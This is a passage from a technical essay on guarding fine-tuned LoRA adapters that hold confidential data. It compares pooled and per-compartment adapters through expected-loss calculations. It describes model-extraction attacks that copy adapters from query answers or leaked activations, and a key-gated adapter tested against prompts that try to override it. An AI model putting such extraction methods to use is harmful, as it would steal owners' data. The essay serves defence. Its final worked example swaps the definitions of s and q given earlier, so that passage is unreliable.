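Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried this on image classifiers in *StolenLoRA*. Each target was a rank-4 adapter trained on top of a public vision model to recognise birds, flowers, food, indoor scenes or general objects. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training images. A language model wrote varied descriptions of each category, an image generator turned them into pictures, and the attacker sent up to 10,000 of these pictures to the target.

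In the more selective version of the attack, the imitation first classifies each new picture. If it confidently gives the category that the picture was meant to show, the attacker keeps that label without querying the target. The attacker queries the target only about the pictures on which the imitation is least confident.

Wang and colleagues measure success by dividing the imitation's accuracy by the target's. The highest result was 96.6%, for indoor scenes (82.6% accuracy against 85.5%). The selective attack scored between 83.1% and 94.5% on the other datasets. In these tests, the attacker used the same base model as the target. The abstract reads as if 96.6% also applies with a different base model, but the detailed results for that case range only from 48.9% to 76.1%. A private base model therefore makes imitation harder, as well as making a stolen file less useful.

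Hiding probabilities gave only partial protection. When the target returned just a category name, a simpler version of the attack still reached 67.0% accuracy on birds, down from 75.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried training two accurate adapters that spread the remaining probability differently across the other categories. The service picked one at random for each query. This lowered the imitation's accuracy on birds by 23 percentage points for the simpler attack but by less than 10 for the selective one. In a compartment, the owner would also have to guard two adapter files.

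*VeilTune* includes an attack on language models in which the attacker has an unusual role, supplying data for joint training with a company that owns the adapter. The attacker sees some intermediate results that the training protocol reveals, which may be hidden representations (the activations for each token) or the logits of the possible answers.

The adapter had rank 4 and changed two matrices in each of the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million parameters. The attacker saw a single training step. The table shows how often the attacker's copy gave the same answer as the finished adapter. The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive (SST-2) and whether one sentence followed from another (RTE).

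| What the attacker used | Agreement on SST-2 | Agreement on RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own data, without an attack | 90.6% | 72.4% |
| Hidden representations for 32 examples | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| Logits for 32 examples | 93.2% | 66.7% |
| Logits for 32 examples and 512 public sentences | 97.8% | 87.8% |

Hidden representations reveal so much partly because they give the attacker more numbers to fit than the adapter has parameters. By the LoRA size formula, the adapter has 131,072 parameters. A batch of 32 reviews, with an average of 17 tokens each and 1,024 numbers per token, gives the attacker about 557,000 numbers. The logits for the same batch provide only 64.

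*VeilTune*'s headline figure for logits, about 94% agreement, comes from a third protocol in which the attacker saw logits from slightly altered versions of the adapter. A model trained without any attack already agreed with that adapter on 88% of the reviews, so the attack added about six percentage points. The RTE results are better evidence of copying, because models trained separately on a harder task are less likely to agree.

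A compartment's owner should keep hidden representations inside the service. Ordinary users do not need them, but a design that splits the model's layers between the user's computer and a server may send the representations across the network.

### What imitation does not show about secret text

Both studies measured whether two models chose the same category. An imitation can match the target's choices very well without having learned a single sentence of the training data. It also needs to match them only on the kinds of question the attacker asks. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training an imitation with a different base model on the target's own training images. Its predictions were close to the target's on similar images and further away on unrelated ones.

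An imitation can learn a secret only if the secret appears in an answer or influences one. If an adapter holds a random account number and nobody asks about that client, 10,000 answers on other subjects will not reveal it. If the thief does ask and the service gives the number, training an imitation adds nothing. The danger for stored facts is therefore the extraction that canary tests measure. Imitation matters more for a behavioural adapter, where the secret is a method that shows up in many different answers.

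However, a service that writes text can reveal far more per query than an image classifier. A choice among 67 kinds of indoor scene carries at most about 6 bits, so 10,000 replies without probabilities carry at most about 61,000 bits. At 4 bits per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens could carry 20 million bits, five times the estimated content of a million-token compartment. Real answers would include repetition and much that was already in the base model, but the number of queries alone would not prevent a thorough copy.

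Back and colleagues' adapters learned more from 40 question-and-answer pairs per research paper than from the paper's original text. If the same held for a compartment's documents, a thief who knew what to ask about 1,000 documents might rebuild much of a recitation adapter from 40 answers on each, or 40,000 in all.

Query limits are a good defence here because programs send queries much faster than people do. At one query per second, a program sends 10,000 in under three hours. With a limit of 200 per user per day, that would take 50 days, and few staff would notice the limit. The owner should add up queries across accounts, since a thief may have several stolen passwords, and look for users who work through a list of clients or projects in order. A patient insider who asks ordinary questions will still be hard to spot.

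### What a software gate protects

A gate inside the model can make query attacks harder for people without clearance. The best-tested example is LOCKET, Shaaban and Elmahallawy's key-based system. It has a "revealing" adapter, trained on the original documents, and a "defended" adapter, trained on a version with personal details masked or with privacy noise. A small neural network selects the adapter based on the first token of the prompt.

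The gate is hard to trick because the key must be the first token. In these models, the numbers calculated for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing a user writes after the first token can affect which adapter the gate chooses. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested 3,922 prompts, including attempts to override the gate, and all went to the intended adapter. They also put each of the model's 128,259 vocabulary tokens in the first position, and only the key opened the revealing adapter.

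The gate greatly reduced what an outsider could learn. In one test, an attacker had a passage from a court case with a person's name removed and 50 candidate names, and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With Qwen3-8B, the attacker was right 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. In another test, 15,000 generated texts revealed 46 pieces of personal information with the key and no more than 3 without it.

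The defended adapter still leaked some information about which documents it was trained on. On Llama-3.2-1B, a loss-based membership test had an AUC of 0.689 with the key. Without the key, the AUC was 0.628 if the defended adapter was trained on masked documents and 0.503, about chance, if it was trained with privacy noise. Masking names does not hide that a document was in the training data. An owner who wants to keep that secret could give users without clearance only the base model.

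None of this protects a copied file, because the revealing adapter is an ordinary LoRA adapter that a thief can attach to the base model without running the gate. Shaaban and Elmahallawy show that someone who has the model's weights cannot work out the key from them, but a thief who bypasses the gate does not need the key. The results with the correct key are therefore a better guide to what the thief could learn, though they may understate it, because a thief with the weights can also use stronger attacks.

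Shaaban and Elmahallawy write that LOCKET controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned. The two adapters and the gate add about 66 MB of files, which would take about nine minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s.

### Matching protections to thieves

To protect the file itself, the owner must make copies useless or keep the readable version out of reach. The available protections work against different people.

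| Protection | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Someone who takes a disk or backup without the key | Someone using an account or server that can decrypt the file |
| Keys held in hardware | Someone who tries to steal the keys for later use | An intruder who uses the server's permission to decrypt |
| Confidential computing | A cloud administrator, or an intruder elsewhere on the machine | Someone who exploits the approved program, or a user with query access |
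| Secure multi-party training | A training partner who wants the other side's data or adapter | Anyone who steals the finished adapter |
| Access logging | Nobody directly, although it may deter insiders | A thief who does not mind being identified later |

Encryption at rest stores the adapter file in a form that nobody can read without a key. How much it helps depends on where the key is kept. Many systems encrypt the whole disk and unlock it when the computer starts. This protects the data if the disk is stolen, but anyone who logs in with permission to read the adapter still gets the readable version. Encrypting each adapter separately and keeping its key in another system is safer, because storage administrators can then move and back up the files without being able to use them.

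Each compartment also needs its own key and its own list of people who can authorise the key's use. If one service account can decrypt every adapter, an intruder who takes over that account can read the whole store, even if each compartment has a separate key.

A hardware security module stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Typically, the server sends the module an adapter's encrypted key, and the module decrypts it if the server has permission. An intruder on the server can make the same request, so the module does not protect an adapter that the server is allowed to open. It does prevent the intruder from taking a master key that would unlock old backups and future adapters. The owner can also limit how many adapters a server may open per hour and raise an alarm when the server tries to open one that no user has requested.

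The server must decrypt an adapter before using it, and a thief could then copy it from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program so that the machine's administrator and other software cannot read it. The processor also produces a signed statement identifying the running program, and the key system releases the adapter's key only if that program is on its approved list. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the protection must also cover that processor and its connection to the rest of the machine.

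This protection suits an owner who rents servers and does not fully trust the company that runs them. It does not help if the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, or if the program responds to someone using a stolen password. Since the Intel TDX design for private LoRA inference protects only a single adapter, an owner with very sensitive compartments could run each compartment's adapter in a separate protected program, but would then have to load the base model several times.

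Secure multi-party training, the method behind VeilTune, protects two organisations that train an adapter together only from each other. They split every secret number into two random-looking shares, neither of which reveals anything alone. For example, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, they could split 37 into 82 and 55, which add up to 137 and wrap around to 37. Their two computers do all the training on these shares, exchanging messages for most steps that go beyond addition.

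This prevented the copying attack and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but it required a lot of communication. Training on film reviews took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, and each side exchanged 3.9 TB, or about 48 MB for each of the roughly 82,000 tokens processed, counting repeats. At the same rate, a single pass over a million-token compartment would take 48 TB, and a model with 7 billion parameters would need far more than one with 355 million. The proof also assumes that both sides follow the protocol and that neither works with the party that supplies the random numbers.

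When training ends, VeilTune's protocol gives the complete adapter to the company that owns it. The adapter is then an ordinary file, and VeilTune does not cover attacks on it. An organisation that trains on its own data with its own staff gains nothing from the method.

Logs can establish how much a thief took, although logging alone does not prevent theft. The key system should record every request to decrypt an adapter, along with the account, the server and the user query that led to it. The owner should send these records to a separate system that the adapter servers' administrators cannot change. A log of file access alone will miss a copied backup disk, but if the thief needs the key to read that disk, the key system will record the request.

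After a theft, the owner can make some of the stolen contents worthless. If the owner can tell from the logs that an intruder opened only two of a hundred adapters, they can replace the passwords and encryption keys in those two compartments and warn the clients whose details were there. Without reliable logs, the owner has to assume that the intruder opened every adapter the intruder's account could reach. An unpublished discovery cannot be replaced, which is a reason to most tightly limit who can decrypt the adapter that holds it and where that adapter can run.

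## Whether splitting secrets into adapters raises or lowers the value of one theft

Splitting ten compartments' secrets among ten adapters limits what a thief gets from one file, but the owner then has ten files to guard, and thefts may be more frequent than with a single pooled adapter. To compare the two designs, the owner has to estimate both how much a theft would yield and how often thefts would happen.

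### Small files and separate files

Using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning produces a smaller file. Dividing the secrets among several adapters changes what each file holds but does not necessarily make the files smaller. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a rank-16 adapter takes up 80 MB whether it holds one compartment or all of them. The ease of copying a small file is therefore a concern for any adapter, including a pooled one.

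The owner can also avoid training by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents stay in an access-controlled store, and the system searches those the user may read and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

| Design | What a thief takes | What it contains | What the owner can restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | One 14 GB file | Material from every compartment, in a complete working model | The whole model |
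| One pooled adapter | One 80 MB file | Material from every compartment | The whole adapter |
| Separate adapters | One or more 80 MB files | Material from one compartment per file | Each adapter |
| Documents only, no training | The documents themselves | The exact text | Each document |

In the three designs that involve training, the documents normally still exist. An adapter is an extra copy of them, with some details missing, and the owner has to protect both.

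### A simple model of expected loss

Suppose the owner loses 1 unit for each of the ten compartments whose secrets a thief gets. The expected loss over a year is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The probabilities below are invented to show how the comparison works.

If the pooled adapter has a 2% chance of being stolen, the expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The expected loss is the same for ten separate adapters that each have an independent 2% chance of theft (10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.2).

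| | One pooled adapter | Ten separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of a single theft | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one theft | 2% | 18.3% |
| Chance of losing three or more compartments | 2% | 0.09% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 2% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |

In this case, splitting cuts the value of a single theft to a tenth and leaves the expected loss unchanged. When the compartments share no secrets, splitting lowers the expected loss only if the average theft probability, weighted by each compartment's value, is lower than the pooled adapter's.

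Some owners would still prefer one design over the other. If losing everything would also ruin the company, at an extra cost of 20, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 for the pooled adapter and still 0.2 for the separate ones. If instead every theft costs another 0.5 for an investigation and warning clients, the expected loss is 0.21 for the pooled adapter and 0.3 for the separate ones, because the owner expects ten times as many thefts with separate adapters.

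Small files can also raise the probability of theft. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing a 14 GB model and a 2% chance of stealing an 80 MB adapter, moving from full fine-tuning to a pooled adapter doubles the expected loss from 0.1 to 0.2. An owner who splits the adapter may also lower the rank, since each file has less to hold. If these smaller files each have a 3% chance of being stolen, the expected loss is 0.3, and the chance of at least one theft is 26%.

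A compartment adapter may also give a thief a fuller copy of its secrets. Fleshman and colleagues found that adapters trained on smaller sets of documents tended to predict those documents better, probably because the adapters had more parameters per training token. When the researchers retrained a single adapter on a growing number of months of news, it became worse at predicting the first month. If a thief could recover 50% of each compartment's value from the pooled adapter but 90% from a compartment adapter, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.18 respectively. This gap would shrink if the owner trained the pooled adapter long enough to be equally useful.

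### Fewer people and agents with access

The best reason to expect theft to be less likely is that fewer people need each adapter. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define the principle of least privilege as giving every user and program only the access needed for its job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses their access. They cite the military "need-to-know" rule as an example.

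A pooled adapter makes this principle hard to apply, because anyone who can query it can ask about every compartment. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011) describes how US agencies shared information more widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The wide availability of State Department cables made a massive leak through WikiLeaks possible.

Suppose 100 people and software agents have accounts, and each account gives thieves a 0.02% chance per year of stealing whatever it can reach. If all 100 accounts can reach the pooled adapter, the chance that it is stolen is about 2% per year. With separate adapters, the chance for each one depends on how many accounts can reach it.

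| Share of accounts with access to each adapter | Theft probability for each adapter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| 86% | 1.7% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 2% | 0.2 |

If each account needs only one compartment, splitting cuts the expected loss by 90%. The benefit shrinks as people hold more clearances. *Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA, 1977), an internal study, reported that 86% of the agency's employees had access to the compartment for intercepted communications and 60% to the one for aerial and satellite photography. Some staff treated the letters on their badges as a status symbol and collected clearances they did not need. The agency also had no central place to check which clearances a person held.

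If one software agent serves every department, its account needs access to every adapter, so a thief who takes over that account gets the same secrets as they would by stealing a pooled adapter. The owner can avoid this by giving the agent only the clearances of the person it is working for, and only for the current task.

### One breach of a shared store

The calculation for ten adapters assumed that the thefts were independent. They aren't if one administrator's password protects all ten, because anyone who has it can take any of them. Saltzer and Schroeder compare information under a single form of protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of the diamonds.

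Let s be the probability that a thief takes the whole store, and q the probability that a thief takes a particular adapter in some other way. The expected loss for ten equal compartments is then

10 × [s + (1 − s)q].

| Storage | s | q | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store, as exposed as the pooled adapter | 2% | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| One store with better protection | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| Ten stores with nothing in common | 0 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

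If the store of adapters is as exposed as the pooled adapter was, splitting slightly raises the expected loss, because thieves can also steal single files. The owner benefits only after reducing the chance of losing the whole store.

If one account can open every adapter's folder, a thief who gains access to that account can take all the adapters, even if the folders are separate. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since each could leak information between them. For adapters, these include the backup system, the key service and the server that answers questions. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend locks that need two keys, held by different people or programs. If a thief has an independent 2% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting both is 0.04%, but this protection is lost if one administrator holds both keys.

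Separately stored adapters can end up together in memory when a system has to answer quickly. Back and colleagues found that loading adapters from disk for each question was too slow, so they loaded all the adapters relevant to a document into the graphics processor's memory beforehand. An organisation that did this for every compartment would have a second shared store in memory, even if it kept the files on separate disks.

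### Letting the thief choose

Compartments are rarely worth the same. Suppose one is worth 5.5 and the other nine are worth 0.5 each, which still adds up to 10. A thief who takes one adapter at random gets 1 on average. If the file names show which department each adapter belongs to, the thief can take the one worth 5.5.

How splitting affects expected loss depends on whether it gives thieves more opportunities. The table covers the case in which a thief who gets in can take only one file.

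| Chance that a thief gets in | Pooled adapter | Separate, chosen at random | Separate, best one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20% | Not applicable | 0.2 | 1.1 |

If the chance of a break-in stays at 2%, splitting still lowers the expected loss, even against a thief who knows what to take. If storing ten files in ten places raises that chance to 20%, the expected loss from such a thief is more than five times that of the pooled adapter. The two expected losses are equal when splitting raises the chance to about 3.6%.

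Labels can attract attention as well as help a thief search. According to the CIA's study, some people added codewords to publications to get readers' attention, and one agency had a reputation for compartmenting information because it was important, even if it was not especially sensitive. A folder named after a secret project can attract attention in the same way. The owner can give adapters random names and store the list of names elsewhere, but a thief with the base model can still find an adapter's subject by running it. Random names help mainly when the thief has time to copy only one or two files before anyone notices.

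Separate adapters also let the owner guard the most valuable one most heavily. Suppose the owner shifts protection toward the compartment worth 5.5, which lowers its theft probability to 0.5% but raises the probability for the others to 3%. The expected loss is 5.5 × 0.005 + 4.5 × 0.03, or about 0.16, compared with 0.2 if every adapter had a 2% chance of theft. With a pooled adapter, the owner must protect every secret equally.

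### Secrets that overlap or belong together

The same secret may appear in several compartments. Suppose each compartment contains 0.5 of its own secrets, and all ten also contain one shared secret worth 5. The total is still 10, so the expected loss for the pooled adapter is still 0.2. With separate adapters, the thief needs only one of the ten to get the shared secret:

10 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.183 = 1.0.

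Splitting has made the expected loss five times as large and raised the yield of a single theft from 1 to 5.5. Even if only two compartments contain the shared secret, the expected loss is about 0.3.

The owner can remove the shared secret from the ten compartments and put it in an eleventh. If each of the eleven adapters has a 2% chance of theft, the expected loss returns to 0.2. Moving the secret works for a password or a client list, but may not work for an insight that explains the results in many reports. In that case, those reports belong in one compartment, as Segal and colleagues require for access levels that share secrets.

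Other secrets are worth more together. A rival who steals the recipe for a new material may be unable to make it without the factory settings, which another compartment holds. Suppose each of the ten compartments is worth 0.5 alone, and having all ten adds another 5. The expected loss for the pooled adapter is still 0.2, but for ten independent adapters it is about 0.1, because a thief will almost never get the full set. If all ten are in one store with a 2% chance of theft, the expected loss is again 0.2.

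Separating such secrets also makes them less useful to the owner's staff. The CIA's study partly attributes the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor to the handling of decoded Japanese messages. Distribution was so limited that the commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive them, and nobody combined them with other information into a coherent picture. The Congressional Research Service reports that investigators of the 2001 attacks similarly found many clues in different agencies' files.

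Back and colleagues measured a small version of this problem. They trained either one rank-16 adapter on a whole story of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens or a rank-4 adapter on each section of about 2,000 tokens, then asked questions that could require facts from several sections. They scored answers by how closely they matched the expected wording. On Llama-3.1-8B, the single adapter scored 27.1, compared with 20.0 for the section adapter that best matched each question, 22.4 for the best three merged, and 13.1 for the model without an adapter. The single adapter also did better than the separate ones on the other three base models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

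Choosing and merging adapters caused some of this loss, so the loss does not measure the effect of separation alone. It still shows that, before splitting the data, an owner should test questions that cross compartment boundaries. If staff often need answers to such questions, they will ask for more clearances or for combined adapters, and either will reduce the security benefit.

### Whether combined adapters recreate the pooled one

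If the system combines a user's adapters into one file and stores it, the amount of information a thief could get from each compartment depends on how the adapters were combined.

Concatenation preserves all the information in the adapters it combines. It joins the A matrices of several adapters end to end, and does the same with their B matrices. Three rank-16 adapters become one rank-48 adapter whose correction is the sum of the original three. Each adapter's numbers stay together in the file, so a thief who knows the original ranks can separate the original adapters. Some versions also scale the numbers down so that the result is an average, but a thief can reverse this by multiplying.

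Averaging loses more. Some software averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately and then multiplies the results. With two adapters, this gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂).

Half of the terms pair one adapter's A with the other's B, which neither adapter learned to use.

Fleshman and colleagues used perplexity to measure the effect of combining adapters. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if 10 tokens were equally likely. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on a compartment's documents was 2.4 with the selector's top-ranked adapter, 19.5 with the top two averaged, and 25.8 with the top three averaged. It was 15.2 when the adapter trained on the documents was unavailable and the system used another. Averaging two adapters gave higher perplexity than this substitution for three of the four base models they tested.

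Other merging methods, such as TIES, keep more. TIES drops the smallest changes in each adapter, then resolves conflicts over whether a number should go up or down before averaging. In Back and colleagues' test on research papers, three adapters merged this way answered about as well as one adapter trained on all the papers. An adapter merged with TIES could therefore give a thief about as much as a pooled adapter trained on the same compartments.

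*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) merged adapters for different subjects according to each user's permissions. On short factual questions, the merged adapters were right only about 0.5% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2% with Mistral-7B. It is unclear how much merging contributed to these low scores, because the paper gives two very different figures for how much a single adapter improved Llama's accuracy, about 1 percentage point and about 12. In a membership test on the separate adapters, the average AUC was 0.65, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their design does not provide strict isolation. Every subject's adapter builds on a shared baseline adapter, so an owner who copied the design would have to keep the compartments' secrets out of that baseline.

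A merged adapter that answers badly may still contain the secrets, so the owner should run the extraction tests on each merged file.

Keeping many combined files also increases the number of copies of each secret. Suppose the owner of ten compartments keeps the ten original adapters and a merged adapter for each of the 45 pairs. Each compartment's secrets are then in ten files. If each file has an independent 2% chance of theft and a stolen file reveals everything in it, there is an 18.3% chance that a thief gets any given compartment, and the expected loss is 1.83. This is about nine times the expected loss for the pooled adapter.

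Combining adapters in memory for each question and deleting the result afterwards avoids these extra files. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the server at the time, or one who takes over the account of a user with every clearance.

### Why splitting is different from secret sharing

Cryptographers also divide secrets into pieces, but each piece is useless alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes how to split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them can recover it, while any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

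In the simplest case, any two pieces are enough to recover the secret. The owner hides the secret as the starting height of a straight line with a random slope, and each piece is the line's height at a different point. Suppose the secret is 64, the slope is 20, and numbers wrap around at 101. The heights at points 1, 2 and 3 are 84, 3 and 23. Someone with only the 84 cannot rule out any secret, because every possible starting height has exactly one slope that gives 84 at point 1. Someone who also has the 3 can work out that the slope is 20 and subtract it from 84 to get 64. To require three pieces, the owner uses a curve with one more random number, and each further piece required adds another.

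A thief who has the base model and one compartment adapter can use everything in that adapter without the other nine. Stealing a tenth of the adapters gives the thief a tenth of the secrets, or more if the secrets overlap, while stealing a tenth of the shares could give them nothing.

Shares have another advantage after a theft. Shamir notes that the owner can issue new shares of the same secret, and a thief cannot combine old shares with new ones. Changing the shares regularly therefore stops a thief from collecting enough of them over several years. Retraining an adapter does not have this effect, because the stolen copy still works. A thief who steals one compartment's adapter this year and another's next year can use both.

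The owner can protect a stored adapter with secret sharing, by encrypting the file and dividing its key among three officers so that any two can authorise its use. A thief who gets one officer's share learns nothing about the key. But secret sharing does not protect an adapter once the server has decrypted it, so it suits backups and rarely used adapters better than adapters that staff use all day.

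### Leaving the documents where they are

An owner who trains no adapters has fewer copies of the secrets to protect. Suppose the document store has a 1% chance of theft, for an expected loss of 0.1. Adding a pooled adapter with an independent 2% chance of theft raises the total to 0.3. Adding ten well-separated adapters instead, each with a 0.2% chance, raises it only to 0.12, which is still more than the expected loss from the documents alone.

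A document store also allows more precise access control than an adapter. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend checking a user's authority each time the user opens any object. A document store can do this for each file, and an administrator can withdraw one document immediately. With an adapter, the system can check permission only for the whole compartment, and removing a document requires retraining. An intruder who copies the language model from a RAG system gets none of the secrets in its documents, although one who controls the server can read the passages being used at the time and may be able to request more.

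The model also often answers better when it has the text. Back and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B using QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about articles, and NarrativeQA, which has the story questions described above.

| What the model could use | QuALITY accuracy | NarrativeQA score |
|---|---|---|
| No document and no adapter | 32.0% | 13.1 |
| One adapter trained on the document | 42.4% | 27.1 |
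| Retrieved passages | 63.8% | 29.2 |
| The whole document | 70.2% | 33.8 |
| The whole document and three merged adapters | 69.2% | 38.8 |

The text was far more useful than an adapter on QuALITY and somewhat more useful on NarrativeQA. Using both gave the best score on NarrativeQA, but the owner would then have to protect both the documents and the adapters.

Adapters have some practical advantages. Fleshman and colleagues point out that each of their adapters represented more than 50 million tokens on average, far more than fits in a prompt, and that RAG fails if the search misses a relevant document. Processing long passages for every question also takes time. When Back and colleagues timed 30 questions about one story, using preloaded adapters took less total time than putting the whole story in the prompt. In a small test on 30 very long documents, Qwen3-8B answered 30% of questions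 correctly with adapters, compared with 20% with either the full text or retrieved passages.

Training adapters could also improve security by letting the owner move the original documents to an offline archive. In a RAG system, they must stay connected to the service that answers questions. If moving them cut the archive's theft probability to 0.1%, its expected loss would be 0.01. The total for the archive and well-separated adapters would be about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the connected store. This benefit disappears if staff still need the originals to check the adapter's answers, which is likely when exact figures matter.

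### The arguments for and against splitting

The case for splitting assumes that a theft will eventually happen. If one does, splitting means the owner has to warn clients and replace passwords in one compartment instead of all ten.

However, the owner must also know everywhere that a compartment's secrets are stored. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *CIA HUMINT Compartmentation*, US intelligence officials could not be sure they had handed over all the restricted reports on Iraq's weapons, because searching across compartments was so hard. An owner with dozens of adapters and combined versions could have the same trouble after a theft, so the benefit depends on keeping a complete list of files.

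The best argument for pooling is that one place is easier to guard than ten. Shamir says the most secure arrangement is to keep a key in a single, well-guarded location, and warns that storing copies elsewhere increases the danger of a breach. If spending the whole security budget on one pooled adapter reduced its theft probability to 0.1%, the expected loss would be 0.01, half that of ten adapters at 0.2% each.

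An adapter is harder to lock away than a key, though, because staff use it throughout the day. Every person and agent with any clearance would have to use the pooled adapter, and anyone using one of their accounts could question it about everything. A 0.1% probability is plausible only for a very small group. If everyone in that group already has every clearance, pooling is better, since splitting would add files without reducing anyone's access.

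If the owner has split the secrets into separate adapters, a thief with one employee's password gets only that employee's compartments instead of all of them. Splitting makes no difference against a competent intruder who controls the storage system, because they will take the whole store. It therefore protects better against stolen accounts and dishonest staff than against an outsider with administrator access.

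### How to decide

US intelligence agencies developed rules against creating too many compartments. According to a CIA memorandum from after 1978, two of the conditions for creating one were that normal safeguards were insufficient and that reasonably few people needed access. The Director of Central Intelligence also directed agencies to distribute secrets at the lowest level of compartmentation that would meet the recipients' official needs. Both rules suit adapters, because each new compartment adds a file, a list of cleared users and more possible combinations.

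An organisation can make the decision in six steps:

1. Test whether the model answers well enough with the documents in its prompt. If so, train an adapter only if it would let the owner move the documents somewhere safer.
2. Estimate v, the value of each compartment to a thief or the cost of losing it. List any secrets that appear in more than one compartment, and move them or merge those compartments.
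3. Count the people and agents who need each compartment, including those who need several. If most of them need most of the compartments, use a pooled adapter.
4. Estimate P, the theft probability for a pooled adapter, s, the probability of losing the whole store of separate adapters, and q, the probability of losing each adapter in some other way.
5. Use the canary and extraction tests to estimate c, the share of a compartment's value that a thief could recover from each kind of adapter.
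6. Calculate the expected loss for both designs, including any combined adapters the system would keep.

If there are no overlapping secrets and no stored combinations, the two expected losses are

pooled: P × c × (total value)

separate: the sum over all compartments of v × c × [s + (1 − s)q].

Suppose ten compartments are worth 1 each, and a thief could recover 60% of their value from a pooled adapter and 90% from separate ones. If the chance that the pooled adapter is stolen (P) is 2%, the expected loss is 0.12. If the chance that any given separate adapter is stolen alone (s) is 0.5%, and the chance that all ten are stolen together (q) is 0.3%, the expected loss is about 0.07, so splitting is better. If s is 1.5% instead, the expected loss is about 0.16, and pooling is better.

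The owner cannot know these probabilities precisely, so it is more useful to find the point where the decision changes. In this example, splitting is better when s is below about 1%. An owner who cannot tell whether s is above or below that should first reduce the number of accounts that can open every adapter.
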